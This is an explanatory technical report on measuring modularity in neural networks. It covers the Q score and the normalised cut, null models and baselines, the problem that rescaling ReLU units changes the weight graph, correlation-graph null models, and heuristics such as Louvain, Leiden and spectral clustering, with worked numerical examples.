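# Null models, statistical significance and resolution limits in neural network modularity scores

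## What a modularity score measures and why it needs a comparison

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a single number on to the next layer. A weight near zero means that one neuron hardly affects another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a sentence. A trained network has thousands or billions of weights, and nobody can see how it works by reading through them.

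If a neural network's neurons fell into modules, meaning groups with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest, an engineer could study the network one piece at a time. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to look for modules. It is also the usual motive in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

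Other researchers care more about where modules come from. Animals have separate organs, such as the heart and liver, while neural networks produced by simulated evolution tend not to divide into modules. A team that formed at the 2022 AI Safety Camp starts from this contrast in *Introduction*, the project post of a series called *Selection Theorems*. One theory is that modules help when the environment keeps changing in one respect but not in others, because a modular organism then has to alter only one part. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, argue instead that connections take resources to build and maintain, and that modular networks need fewer of them. The AI Safety Camp team tried to reproduce a well-known experiment behind the first theory and got non-modular networks under a wide range of settings. Settling an argument like this requires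 a numerical measure of how modular each network is.

### Graphs, degrees and partitions

The two commonly used modularity scores both apply to graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of the pairs. For a neural network, the nodes are usually the neurons and the edges are the connections between them. Each edge has an edge weight, a non-negative number that represents the strength of the connection.

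The degree of a node is the sum of the weights of all edges at that node. If every edge has weight 1, this is the number of edges. Newman justifies the definition in *Analysis of weighted networks* by replacing an edge of weight 3 with three parallel edges of weight 1 and counting as before. The same replacement extends the formula for the first score to weighted graphs, so the examples below can use edges of weight 1 without loss of generality. Multiplying every weight in the graph by the same factor leaves that score unchanged, as *On the Complexity of Newman's Community Finding Approach* (2011) points out.

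A partition divides all the nodes of a graph into groups that do not overlap. Both scores apply to a partition, so scoring the graph itself requires finding its best partition first.

### The modularity score Q

Newman and Girvan introduced the first score in 2004 because they had a problem with their own algorithms. These always returned some division into groups, even for a random network with no groups worth finding. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, therefore wanted a way to tell good divisions from bad ones. The obvious candidate is the share of edges that fall inside groups. But anyone can get a perfect mark on that by putting all the nodes into one group. So they subtracted the share that chance alone would put there:

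Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of edges in the whole graph, l is the number of edges inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. In a weighted graph, L and l are total edge weights instead. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group.

The second term is the approximate chance that both ends of an edge would fall in the group if the edges were rewired at random. If we cut every edge in the middle, we get 2L loose ends, of which d belong to the group. If we then rejoin the ends at random, each end of a new edge has about a d/2L chance of belonging to the group, so the chance that both do is about (d/2L)². Every node keeps its degree, so a group doesn't score higher merely because its nodes are well connected. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the first part of the score the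 edge contribution and the second part the degree tax.

Q is the share of edges that fall within groups minus the share expected under the null model, and this subtraction limits what a partition can score. With all nodes in one group, both shares are 1, so Q is 0. With k groups, the expected share is at least 1/k, so Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/k. Two groups can reach 0.5 at most, and no graph reaches 1. A bad partition can score below zero.

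Take a small case. Nodes A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one edge joins C to D. That makes 7 edges and 14 edge ends. Each triangle has 3 edges inside it and a total degree of 7: two ends for each inner edge, and one for the bridge. So

Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] = 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.357

Each triangle contains 3 edges, compared with 1.75 expected by chance. Moving C to the second group lowers the score to 0.122, and putting every node in its own group lowers it to −0.173. No partition of this graph scores higher than the two triangles, so their score of 0.357 is the graph's maximum modularity, written Q*.

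### The normalised cut

The second score comes from computer vision. Shi and Malik wanted to divide a photograph into regions by treating pixels as nodes and joining similar pixels with heavy edges. An older method looked for the minimum cut, the division that severs the least total edge weight. *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik, 2000) explains that the minimum cut tends to separate just a few stray nodes from the rest, because cutting off a node with very few edges severs very little weight.

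Their remedy was to divide the cut by the size of what it cuts off. For each group, take the weight of the edges that leave it and divide by the group's total degree. The sum over all groups is the normalised cut, or n-cut. Lower means more modular, the reverse of Q. In the two-triangle graph one edge leaves each triangle, and each triangle has total degree 7, so

n-cut = 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7 = 0.286

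Suppose a seventh node is attached to E by a single edge. Separating the new node cuts one edge, as does separating the triangles at the bridge, so the plain cut is 1 in both cases. The n-cut is lower for the bridge (1/7 + 1/9 = 0.25) than for the new node (1/1 + 1/15 = 1.07).

Filan and colleagues explain that the n-cut can also be read as a probability. Suppose we pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes, with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The chance that this edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. For the two triangles, that is 0.286/2, or one in seven, because one of the seven edge ends at each triangle belongs to the bridge.

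If all k groups have the same total degree, Q = 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k, so for a given k either score can be calculated from the other. For the triangles this gives Q = 1 − 0.5 − 0.143 = 0.357, as before. An investigator maximising Q can let the number of groups vary and keep the division with the highest score. Minimising n-cut requires fixing k beforehand, because a single group containing every node has no edges leaving it and gets a perfect score of zero. Two n-cuts with different k are not comparable.

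### Null models and baselines

A null model is a rule for generating random networks that keep some features of the observed network and randomize the rest. Q already includes one, which cuts and rejoins edges so that every node keeps its degree but its connections are randomized. This doesn't fully account for chance, so a score well above zero isn't necessarily meaningful.

That would be right if someone had fixed the partition in advance. But nobody knows the modules of a trained network beforehand, so an algorithm searches many partitions for the one with the highest Q. Random graphs can also score high, because random wiring is never perfectly even and the search finds groups of nodes that happen to be more densely connected. The fair comparison is between the best partition of the observed network and the best partitions of random ones.

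The two-triangle graph is small enough to do this completely. Keep the degrees, so that C and D have three edges each and the other four nodes have two. Allow no doubled edges and no edge from a node to itself. There are exactly 54 ways to wire the six nodes up, and they come in four shapes:

| Shape of the wiring | Number of wirings | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles joined by an edge | 6 | 0.357 |
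| Ring of six, with a chord that closes off one triangle | 24 | 0.204 |
| Ring of six, with a chord across the middle | 12 | 0.122 |
| Ring of five, with the sixth node tied to two nodes that are not neighbours | 12 | 0.122 |

The average Q* over all 54 wirings is 0.185, about half the score of the two triangles, so zero is the wrong baseline. One in nine of these random wirings is itself two triangles joined by an edge. Six nodes are therefore too few to rule out chance, even when the modules look this clean. Chance would be much less likely to produce two groups of fifty neurons joined by a single edge.

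Comparing a network's best partition with random partitions of the same network is likely to suggest modules whether or not they are there. McDiarmid and Skerman show that, for any graph with at least one edge, assigning the nodes at random to two or more groups with equal chances gives an expected Q below zero. (For the two triangles, with a coin flip per node, it is −0.087.) Almost any search will find a partition with a higher Q than that, on almost any graph.

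Researchers compare a trained network's score with a baseline. The baseline scores can come from a null model or from untrained networks of the same design with random weights. Filan and colleagues used both kinds in an early study of trained networks. The AI Safety Camp team builds a baseline into its measure by normalising Q against the average for randomly assigned edges.

The result of the comparison depends on which features of the trained network the null model preserves. Suppose a trained network has a few neurons with very heavy connections. If the null model scrambles this feature away, the trained network may score unusually high for a reason unrelated to modules. A null model that preserves nearly everything will produce near-copies of the trained network, modules included, so no network could score much higher than its baseline. A claim that a network is "more modular than chance"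 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the null model.

### The 0.3 rule

Many users of Q have skipped all this and relied on a rule-of-thumb value that goes back to the first papers. Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong community structure typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Their examples included artificial graphs with four built-in groups (about 0.5), friendships in a karate club that later split in two (about 0.4) and a network of physicists who write papers together (0.72).

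The wording then became more confident. Newman wrote in *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks* that values above about 0.3 "appear to indicate" significant structure. In the paper on weighted networks, Newman wrote that such values "usually" indicate good divisions. In 2007, Fortunato and Barthélemy wrote in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a score above 0.3 to 0.4 is usually "a clear indication" that the groups are modules.

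The evidence for the rule is that networks with known groups tended to score above 0.3. Showing that networks above 0.3 tend to have groups would also require the scores of networks without any. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn in the same paper that a value of Q is meaningful only in comparison with the value expected for a random graph of the same size. They also show that the highest possible score depends on the number of edges, L. For a connected network the maximum is roughly 1 − 2/√L, or 0.80 with 100 edges and 0.98 with 10,000, so a fixed threshold is harder for a small network to reach than for a large one.

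The rule is still in use. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) present GRAPHIC, a method for studying the errors of image classifiers. The nodes of their graph are image classes, such as "maple tree" or "flatfish", and the edges record how often the network mistakes one class for another. They interpret modularity scores above 0.3 as evidence of meaningful community structure, citing Newman's paper on weighted networks.

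Many of their groups make sense, with trees next to trees and people next to people. But they also describe a case where the score rises as the groups become less meaningful. Late in training, one of their networks makes almost no mistakes on the training images. The graph then has hardly any edges left and the groups become, in their word, "obsolete", yet Q is high.

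## Turning a trained network into a graph

To turn a neural network into a graph, researchers must choose what the nodes and edges represent. If the nodes are neurons, an edge can represent the weight that connects two of them or how similarly they behave.

### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each pair of neurons in adjacent layers gets an edge, weighted by the absolute value of the network's weight between them. All other pairs get no edge, which can itself raise the score, as a later section explains.

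Their standard network classifies 28 × 28 pixel images and has four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each. The resulting graph has 784 + 1,024 + 10 = 1,818 nodes and 399,872 possible edges. About half of those edges touch an input pixel, so leaving out the pixels would roughly halve the number of edges. When a standard algorithm searches such a graph for a high Q, it often returns groups that span too few layers, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) attributes to the wide input connections and the layered wiring.

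The main advantage of this graph is that it requires no data, so two people with the same network get the same graph. The edges also have a direct meaning, because the weight between two neurons is the amount the second neuron's input changes when the first neuron's output rises by 1.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, slide small filters across an image. Each layer produces a stack of maps called channels. Each pair of channels in successive layers has its own small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, which the network reuses at every position in the image.

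Filan and colleagues treat a whole channel as one node because all its positions share the same weights. The edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights connecting them (the L1 norm). For example, nine weights of 0.1 or −0.1 give an edge weight of 0.9. They also tried the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm) and found much the same results. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so the score covers only part of the network.

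Many of these networks also use batch normalisation between layers, which subtracts a channel's average, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift. This makes the raw filter weights misleading, because multiplying all the filters that feed a channel by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, and the division cancels the change. Filan and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by γ/σ before building the graph, so that the edges reflect what the next layer receives.

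In some networks, skip connections carry a layer's output past the next layers to a later one. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) counts a unit that feeds several layers as several neurons, so the search for groups can put the same unit in more than one group.

### What the weight graph leaves out

The first information lost is the sign of each weight. The standard versions of both scores need non-negative edges, so weights of 2 and −2 produce the same edge. This is reasonable, since a neuron that strongly suppresses another affects it as much as one that strongly excites it. But it hides effects that cancel. If one neuron influences another along two paths that contribute +1 and −1, the net influence is zero, yet the graph still connects them along both paths.

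The graph also doesn't represent biases, the numbers that neurons add to their weighted sums before computing their outputs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron with two incoming weights of 1, inputs between 0 and 1, and a bias of −3 always outputs zero, because its sum never exceeds −1. In the graph, it still has two incoming edges of weight 1, plus its outgoing edges.

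Pruning creates a different problem because it leaves some neurons with no connections. It sets the smallest weights to zero, and Filan and colleagues prune until 90% of the weights are zero. The n-cut divides by a group's total degree, so a group made up only of disconnected neurons would require dividing zero by zero. Filan and colleagues drop these neurons from the graph. Dropping them doesn't change Q, because a node without edges adds nothing to either of its terms.

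Dropping neurons with no connections is harmless, but it doesn't remove every neuron that is irrelevant to the output. A neuron that has lost its outgoing weights but kept some incoming ones stays in the graph, though it can no longer affect the output. Small groups that are almost cut off also stay, and they can dominate the n-cut. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts near zero for this reason when they trained with L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. That was probably sensible, but it means their L2 scores come from a selected set of networks.

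### Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the graph

A more serious problem is that one function can have many different weight graphs. Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c also multiplies its output by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) formally defines this operation as neuron-wise rescaling.

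The numbers in this example are this report's own calculation, not a published result. The network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs and no biases. The straight weights (input 1 to hidden unit 1 to output 1, and likewise for 2) are 1, and the cross weights are 0.5. The natural partition has two lanes, each with one input, one hidden unit and one output.

The total edge weight is 6, of which 4 lies inside the lanes. Each lane has half the total degree, so

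Q = 4/6 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167

Now scale hidden unit 1 by c = 10. Its incoming weights become 10 and 5, and its outgoing weights become 0.1 and 0.05. The total edge weight is now 18.15, with 12.1 inside the lanes. That is still two-thirds. But the first lane now has 72.3% of the total degree and the second has 27.7%, so the expected share is higher:

Q = 12.1/18.15 − (0.723² + 0.277²) = 0.667 − 0.600 = 0.067

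The network gives the same output as before for every possible input, yet the score of this partition has fallen by more than half. The two lanes are no longer even the best partition. Rescaling can also create modules. If we multiply unit 1 by 10 and divide unit 2 by 10, unit 1 is tied tightly to the inputs and unit 2 to the outputs:

| Version of the same function | Q of the two lanes | Best partition | Q* |
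|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.167 | The two lanes | 0.167 |
| Unit 1 scaled by 10 | 0.067 | Inputs with unit 1, outputs with unit 2 | 0.132 |
| Unit 1 scaled by 10, unit 2 by 1/10 | 0.167 | Inputs with unit 1, outputs with unit 2 | 0.490 |

The last version is close to the two-group maximum of 0.5, so it looks almost perfectly modular. Its "modules" are an accident of scale.

Every hidden unit has its own c, so the standard network of Filan and colleagues, with 1,024 hidden neurons, has 1,024 free scale factors. *Flat oceans* (2026) points out that the same rescaling works for convolutional channels and for leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative sums instead of removing them. It fails for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) adds that it fails for two older activation functions, sigmoid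 and tanh. That paper also describes a second symmetry, reordering the neurons in a layer, which holds for every activation function. Reordering is harmless here because it only relabels the nodes.

A factor of 10 is extreme, and I chose it to make the effect easy to see. L2 regularisation discourages such lopsided scales because it penalises squared weights, which at unit 1 add up to 2.5 in the original network and 125 after scaling. Without such a penalty, the scales are less constrained. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) notes that internal scales can drift during training with no benefit to the function. The starting scale also matters. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling changes how fast a unit's incoming weights learn relative to its outgoing ones.

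### Normalising the weights

Filan and colleagues had to deal with this freedom to rescale units when they tried to make networks more clusterable. They added a training penalty that favours graphs with a low n-cut. Training could then reduce the penalty just by rescaling units so that more weights were near zero, because cutting those weights adds little to the n-cut. They wrote that this would not make the network "any more modular in any real sense".

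Their remedy fixes the scale of every hidden neuron after each training step:

1. Put the neuron's incoming weights and its bias into one list, and compute x, the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. If x is not zero, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by √2/x.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by x/√2.

This is a rescaling with c = √2/x, so the network still computes the same function. Afterwards every hidden neuron's incoming list has length √2. They chose that value to keep the benefits of He initialisation, a standard way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks.

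In the example, unit 1 starts with incoming weights of 1 and 0.5, so x = 1.118. The procedure changes them to 1.265 and 0.632, and the outgoing weights to 0.791 and 0.395. After scaling by 10, x is 11.18, and the procedure produces the same four weights. All three versions in the table produce the same graph, with Q* = 0.167.

Normalisation gives the same score to ReLU networks that differ only by rescaling. No scale is the "true" one, and making each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors equal in length would be just as valid but would produce a different graph. The bias also affects the result through x. If unit 1 has a bias of 3, its normalised incoming weights shrink to 0.44 and 0.22, and its outgoing weights grow to 2.26 and 1.13.

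Filan and colleagues describe this step only for training with the penalty. Their general definition of the graph doesn't include it, so an n-cut computed from that definition depends on the scales that training produced. In convolutional networks, folding in batch normalisation removes part of the freedom to rescale, because the size of the incoming filters no longer matters. But we can still multiply a channel's γ and shift by c and divide its outgoing filters by c.

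### Graphs of similar units

The alternative is to run the network on many inputs and join neurons whose activations vary together. Hod and colleagues tried this alongside the weight graph. For each pair of neurons, they computed the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of inputs by one neuron's activation matches the ranking by the other's. They used ranks because neural networks are nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between two neurons' activations. They measured activations before the ReLU, since the ReLU turns all negative values into zero. They used the squared correlation as the edge weight.

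A graph built from correlations between activations reflects biases, at least when the activations are measured after the ReLU, because a bias can keep a neuron's output at zero and so leave no variation to correlate. Rescaling doesn't affect the graph either, since multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 leaves its correlations unchanged. However, the graph depends on the inputs. Two neurons that receive input from neighbouring pixels may correlate merely because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness.

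A group in this graph is also a different thing from a module in the weight graph. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, built similarity graphs of the units within single layers, where no unit has a connection to any other. Their groups are sets of units that do similar jobs. They compared four ways to measure similarity:

- **Covariance:** whether two units rise and fall together across inputs.
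- **Input sensitivity:** whether they respond to the same small changes in the input.
- **Output sensitivity:** whether small changes in the two units move the last layer in the same direction.
- **Loss Hessian:** whether the effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the other unit.

Each of the four measures came in a raw and a normalised form. Rescaling a unit changes all the raw forms but none of the normalised ones, which makes the normalised forms safer for ReLU networks.

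Lange and colleagues trained over 300 networks on handwritten digits and expected the eight measures to agree. The two measures that relate units to the input mostly agreed with each other about which units belong together, as did the two that relate units to the output, but there was little agreement between the two pairs. So one layer can have two quite different sets of "modules", depending on whether its units are grouped by their relation to the input or to the output.

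They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised Q* sharply. They think this happens because dropout turns units into near-copies of each other. A high score on a similarity graph may therefore indicate redundancy rather than separable parts.

### Graphs of transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more kinds of components that can serve as nodes. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two of the 144 heads in the language model GPT-2 if at least one of three possible channels between them passes a selection step, and weights the edge by the number of channels that pass. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 edges, and its Q is 0.283.

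Other graphs are based on joint activity. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and joined neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. It weights each edge by how often two sub-networks are active together and keeps only the heaviest 10% of edges. It uses raw counts because dividing each row of the count matrix by its total would change the modularity calculation.

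Another choice is how to treat negative correlations. For two units with a correlation of −0.8, Hod and colleagues would square the value and draw an edge of 0.64, while the normalised covariance of Lange and colleagues gives 0.8. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), which correlates the activity of attention heads, sets negative values to zero, so there is no edge. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) keeps the sign, and its search penalises a group for negative edges inside it. Squares and absolute values make sense for grouping units that carry the same information, but dropping negative values or keeping their sign is better for finding units that are active together.

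Thresholds are risky as well. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computes correlations among 4,096 units from 1,000 samples and keeps about 20 of the strongest edges per unit. Even if all the units were independent, each would have about 20 chance correlations stronger than roughly 0.09, so this rule produces a graph whether or not there is any structure. A fixed cut-off can instead remove real structure. With a cut-off of 0.5, a group whose members correlate at 0.3 disappears, even if their correlations with everything else are zero.

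### Why correlation graphs need their own null model

For two nodes with degrees k₁ and k₂, the edge weight that Q expects by chance is k₁k₂/2L, where L is again the total edge weight. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what this formula means when the edges are correlations. A unit's degree is then the sum of its correlations with all units. If we standardise the activations, this equals the unit's covariance with T, the summed activity of all units, and 2L equals the variance of T. So

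k₁k₂/2L = (correlation of unit 1 with T) × (correlation of unit 2 with T)

Subtracting this is wrong if "chance" means that the units are independent, because independent units have an expected correlation of zero and the formula generally gives a nonzero value.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli show the size of the error with 1,000 artificial data series in eight groups. The series correlate perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. With equal groups, the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.125 for every pair, which does no harm because it is uniform. With group sizes from 4 to 502, it gives 0.75 for pairs inside the largest group, where the true correlation is 1, and 0.37 for pairs between the largest and second-largest groups, where it is 0. Subtracting the expected value therefore leaves only a quarter of the real correlation inside the largest group, but nearly all of it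 inside the smallest. In this noise-free example, the correct groups would still score highest. With noisy data, the largest group has the smallest margin, and MacMahon and Garlaschelli expect it to be hard to detect.

Randomly rewiring the graph doesn't solve the problem, because correlations constrain each other. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and B and C also correlate at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. Correlation graphs therefore contain many triangles even when the data are pure noise. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), a review, rejects the usual degree-preserving null model because it produces few triangles, which makes an ordinary correlation graph look unusually clustered by comparison. *Transformer Connectomics* uses this kind of null model, swapping edges in a correlation graph while preserving the degrees. A high Q relative to the swapped graphs is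 weak evidence of modules, since a graph of correlations among unrelated heads might also have a higher Q than they do.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli propose three replacements. The simplest sets the expected correlation between different units to zero, which is right for unlimited data. The second allows for the noise in a finite sample. It breaks the correlation matrix into independent patterns of joint activity, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. It treats patterns with eigenvalues up to (1 + √(N/S))² as noise, where N is the number of units and S is the number of samples, which must be larger than N. For 64 units and 10,000 inputs, the limit is 1.17.

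The third also subtracts the strongest pattern if all units share it. In their data on 445 American stocks, noise alone would give eigenvalues up to about 2, but the largest was about 175 because most stocks rise and fall with the market. Something similar could happen in an image network if many neurons respond to overall brightness. Unless we remove the shared pattern, the best partition may put every unit in a single group.

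For neural networks it is often easier to shuffle the data, a traditional method that the review also describes. The analyst shuffles each neuron's activations independently of the other neurons, then recomputes the correlations, builds the graph by the same rule and searches for its best partition. Each neuron keeps its own values but loses any relationship with the others. Unlike the formulas above, this method also works for squared correlations and for graphs with a threshold.

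The choice of null model can determine whether a correlation matrix appears to have significant groups. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested several null models on five empirical correlation matrices. With the third model of MacMahon and Garlaschelli, none of the five had significant groups. With a simpler null model, which treats all units as interchangeable, even matrices that preserved only each unit's total correlation with the rest had significant groups.

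## Finding the best partition, and why random graphs also score high

To measure Q*, we have to find the partition that attains it. The two-triangle graph has six nodes and 203 partitions, so a computer can try them all. A 20-node graph has about 52 trillion partitions, and the standard network of Filan and colleagues has 1,818 nodes, too many for a computer to try every partition.

Exact methods save time by skipping partitions that cannot have the highest modularity. Weng and Hahn (2026), in *Exact computation of the network modularity with branch-and-bound*, assign nodes to groups one at a time and abandon a partial partition once no completion could beat the best partition found so far. This always finds the maximum for a given number of groups, but in the worst case the running time still grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Maximising Q is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would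 also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. McDiarmid and Skerman (2019), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, note that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a score within a fixed factor of Q*.

Researchers therefore use heuristics, which usually find good partitions but don't guarantee how good.

### Louvain, Leiden and simulated annealing

Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced what became the most popular heuristic, the Louvain algorithm. One pass works like this:

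1. Put every node in a group of its own.
2. Take the nodes one at a time. For each node, compute how Q would change if it left its group and joined a neighbour's. Make the move that raises Q most, or leave the node where it is if no move raises Q.
3. Keep going round the nodes until no single move raises Q.
4. Collapse each group into one node. The edges between two groups become one edge with their total weight, and the edges inside a group become a loop on the new node.

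The next pass does the same to the smaller graph, and the algorithm stops when a pass changes nothing.

Louvain is fast because the change in Q is easy to compute. If a node on its own joins a group, Q changes by

w/L − d₁d₂/(2L²)

where w is the weight of the edges between the node and the group, d₁ and d₂ are their total degrees, and L is the total edge weight of the graph. The same formula holds for merging two groups.

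In the two-triangle graph L is 7, so 2L² is 98. Suppose we visit the nodes in alphabetical order. A gains 1/7 − 4/98 = 0.102 by joining B and only 0.082 by joining C, which has a higher degree, so A joins B. B stays with A. C gains 0.163 by joining A and B, compared with 0.051 for joining D. D then joins E for a gain of 0.082, but E leaves D to join F, because that pair is worth 0.102. In the second round D joins E and F. Each triangle is now a community, Q is 0.357, and moving any single node would not raise it. Merging the two triangles would lower Q by 0.357, so the algorithm stops.

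On the 34-node karate club network, Louvain forms six groups in the first pass and four in the second, then stops. Blondel and colleagues also ran it on a network of 118 million web pages, which took 152 minutes. They note that the result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. Most software randomises this order, so two runs on the same graph can return different partitions.

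Louvain can also produce disconnected groups, a defect that went largely unnoticed for a decade. If the only node connecting two halves of a group moves elsewhere, the remaining nodes may stay because none has a better group to join individually. Step 4 then merges the two halves into one node, and nothing can separate them again. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. McDiarmid and Skerman note that every group in a best partition is connected (leaving aside nodes without edges), so a disconnected group proves that the search has missed Q*.

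The Leiden algorithm of Traag and colleagues adds a refinement step before the collapse. Inside each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges them into well-connected subgroups, choosing at random among the merges that raise the score. It then collapses the subgroups instead of the groups, so the next pass can move a subgroup to a different group. This guarantees connected groups, and Leiden is faster than Louvain.

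Simulated annealing is slower but more thorough. It starts from a random partition, proposes random changes, and sometimes accepts one that lowers Q. The chance of accepting such a change falls towards zero as the search goes on. Early on, the search can therefore leave a partition that no single move improves, which Louvain's first phase cannot do.

### Spectral clustering for the n-cut

Minimising the n-cut is NP-hard as well. Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering, using steps adapted from *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007). Spectral clustering gives each neuron a few numbers, so that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers, and then groups neurons whose numbers are close.

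1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A, with the weight between neurons i and j in row i and column j. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a second matrix D, with zeros elsewhere.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per neuron. A small eigenvalue means that heavy edges mostly join neurons with similar numbers.
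4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as the coordinates of a point.
5. Group the points by k-means, which places k centres at random, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

For the two triangles and k = 2, the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.205. The first eigenvector has the same value for every node, so it doesn't help separate them. The second has 1 for A and B, 0.59 for C, −0.59 for D, and −1 for E and F. K-means separates the positive values from the negative ones and recovers the two triangles, a partition with an n-cut of 0.286.

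The n-cut of any partition into k groups is at least the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues, which is 0.205 here. If a search returns an n-cut close to this lower bound, a better search couldn't improve it much.

The result varies with the random starting centres, so the software tries several starts and keeps the one with the tightest groups. Filan and colleagues used 10 starts for most networks and 100 for large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because their clustering was less stable. They set k, the number of groups, to 12. A later section covers how k affects the score.

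### How often heuristics miss the best partition

We can only tell whether a heuristic has found Q* if we know Q*, which restricts the test to small graphs. Aref and Mostajabdaveh (2024) computed the exact maximum for 104 networks with at most 2,812 edges in *Analyzing modularity maximization in approximation, heuristic and graph neural network algorithms*. They then ran eight heuristics on each of the networks, 54 of which were real and 50 artificial with built-in modules.

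The average heuristic found a best partition for 43.9% of the networks. The most successful, an algorithm called Combo that can also split and recombine groups, found one for 90.4%. In an earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023), the average was 19.4% on 80 real and random graphs. The later version used modular graphs instead of random ones, which probably explains some of the difference. Aref and Mostajabdaveh report that finding a high-scoring partition takes far longer when a graph's structure is close to random.

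These failures often lower the score only slightly. On a network of Facebook friends, the maximum is Q* = 0.7157714, with 28 groups. Combo found a partition with only 13 groups that scored 0.7157709, the same to six decimal places. A near-optimal partition is therefore good enough for reporting the score, but not for reporting the number of modules or their members. Across the 104 networks, near-optimal partitions tended to differ from the best partition by much more than their scores would suggest.

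Small changes in the data can also alter the best partition while barely changing Q*. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that deleting a fraction x of a graph's edges changes Q* by less than 2x, so losing 1% of the edges changes it by less than 0.02. But one extra edge can be enough to merge two groups in the best partition.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, explain why such different partitions can score alike. Take a graph with k modules of equal total degree, so that each has a total degree of 2L/k. By the formula for merging groups, putting two of them together changes Q by

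w/L − 2/k²

The merger therefore lowers modularity by at most 2/k², and by less if any edges connect the two modules. The maximum loss is 0.125 with four modules but only 0.005 with 20, and a search can easily overlook a difference that small.

There are also many ways to merge modules. Suppose k modules form a chain, each joined to the next by a single edge. We can cut or keep each of the k − 1 joining edges, so there are 2^(k−1) partitions that never split a module, or 524,288 for 20 modules. If every module is joined to every other, the number for 20 modules rises to about 52 trillion. Good and colleagues call this degeneracy, and it gets worse as the number of modules grows.

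These totals overstate the problem a little because they include partitions that are far from optimal, such as the one that puts all 20 modules into one group and has Q = 0. But if we count only the partitions of the chain whose mergers lower Q by at most 0.02 in total, almost 3,000 remain.

Near-optimal partitions of a network can disagree mainly about its largest modules. Good and colleagues found this in a 482-node network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. They collected many high-scoring partitions, kept the nine largest modules in each and merged the rest. Merging reduced the average distance between partitions by only 0.05%, so almost all the disagreement was about the large modules. In a random graph with the same degrees, it reduced the distance by 13%.

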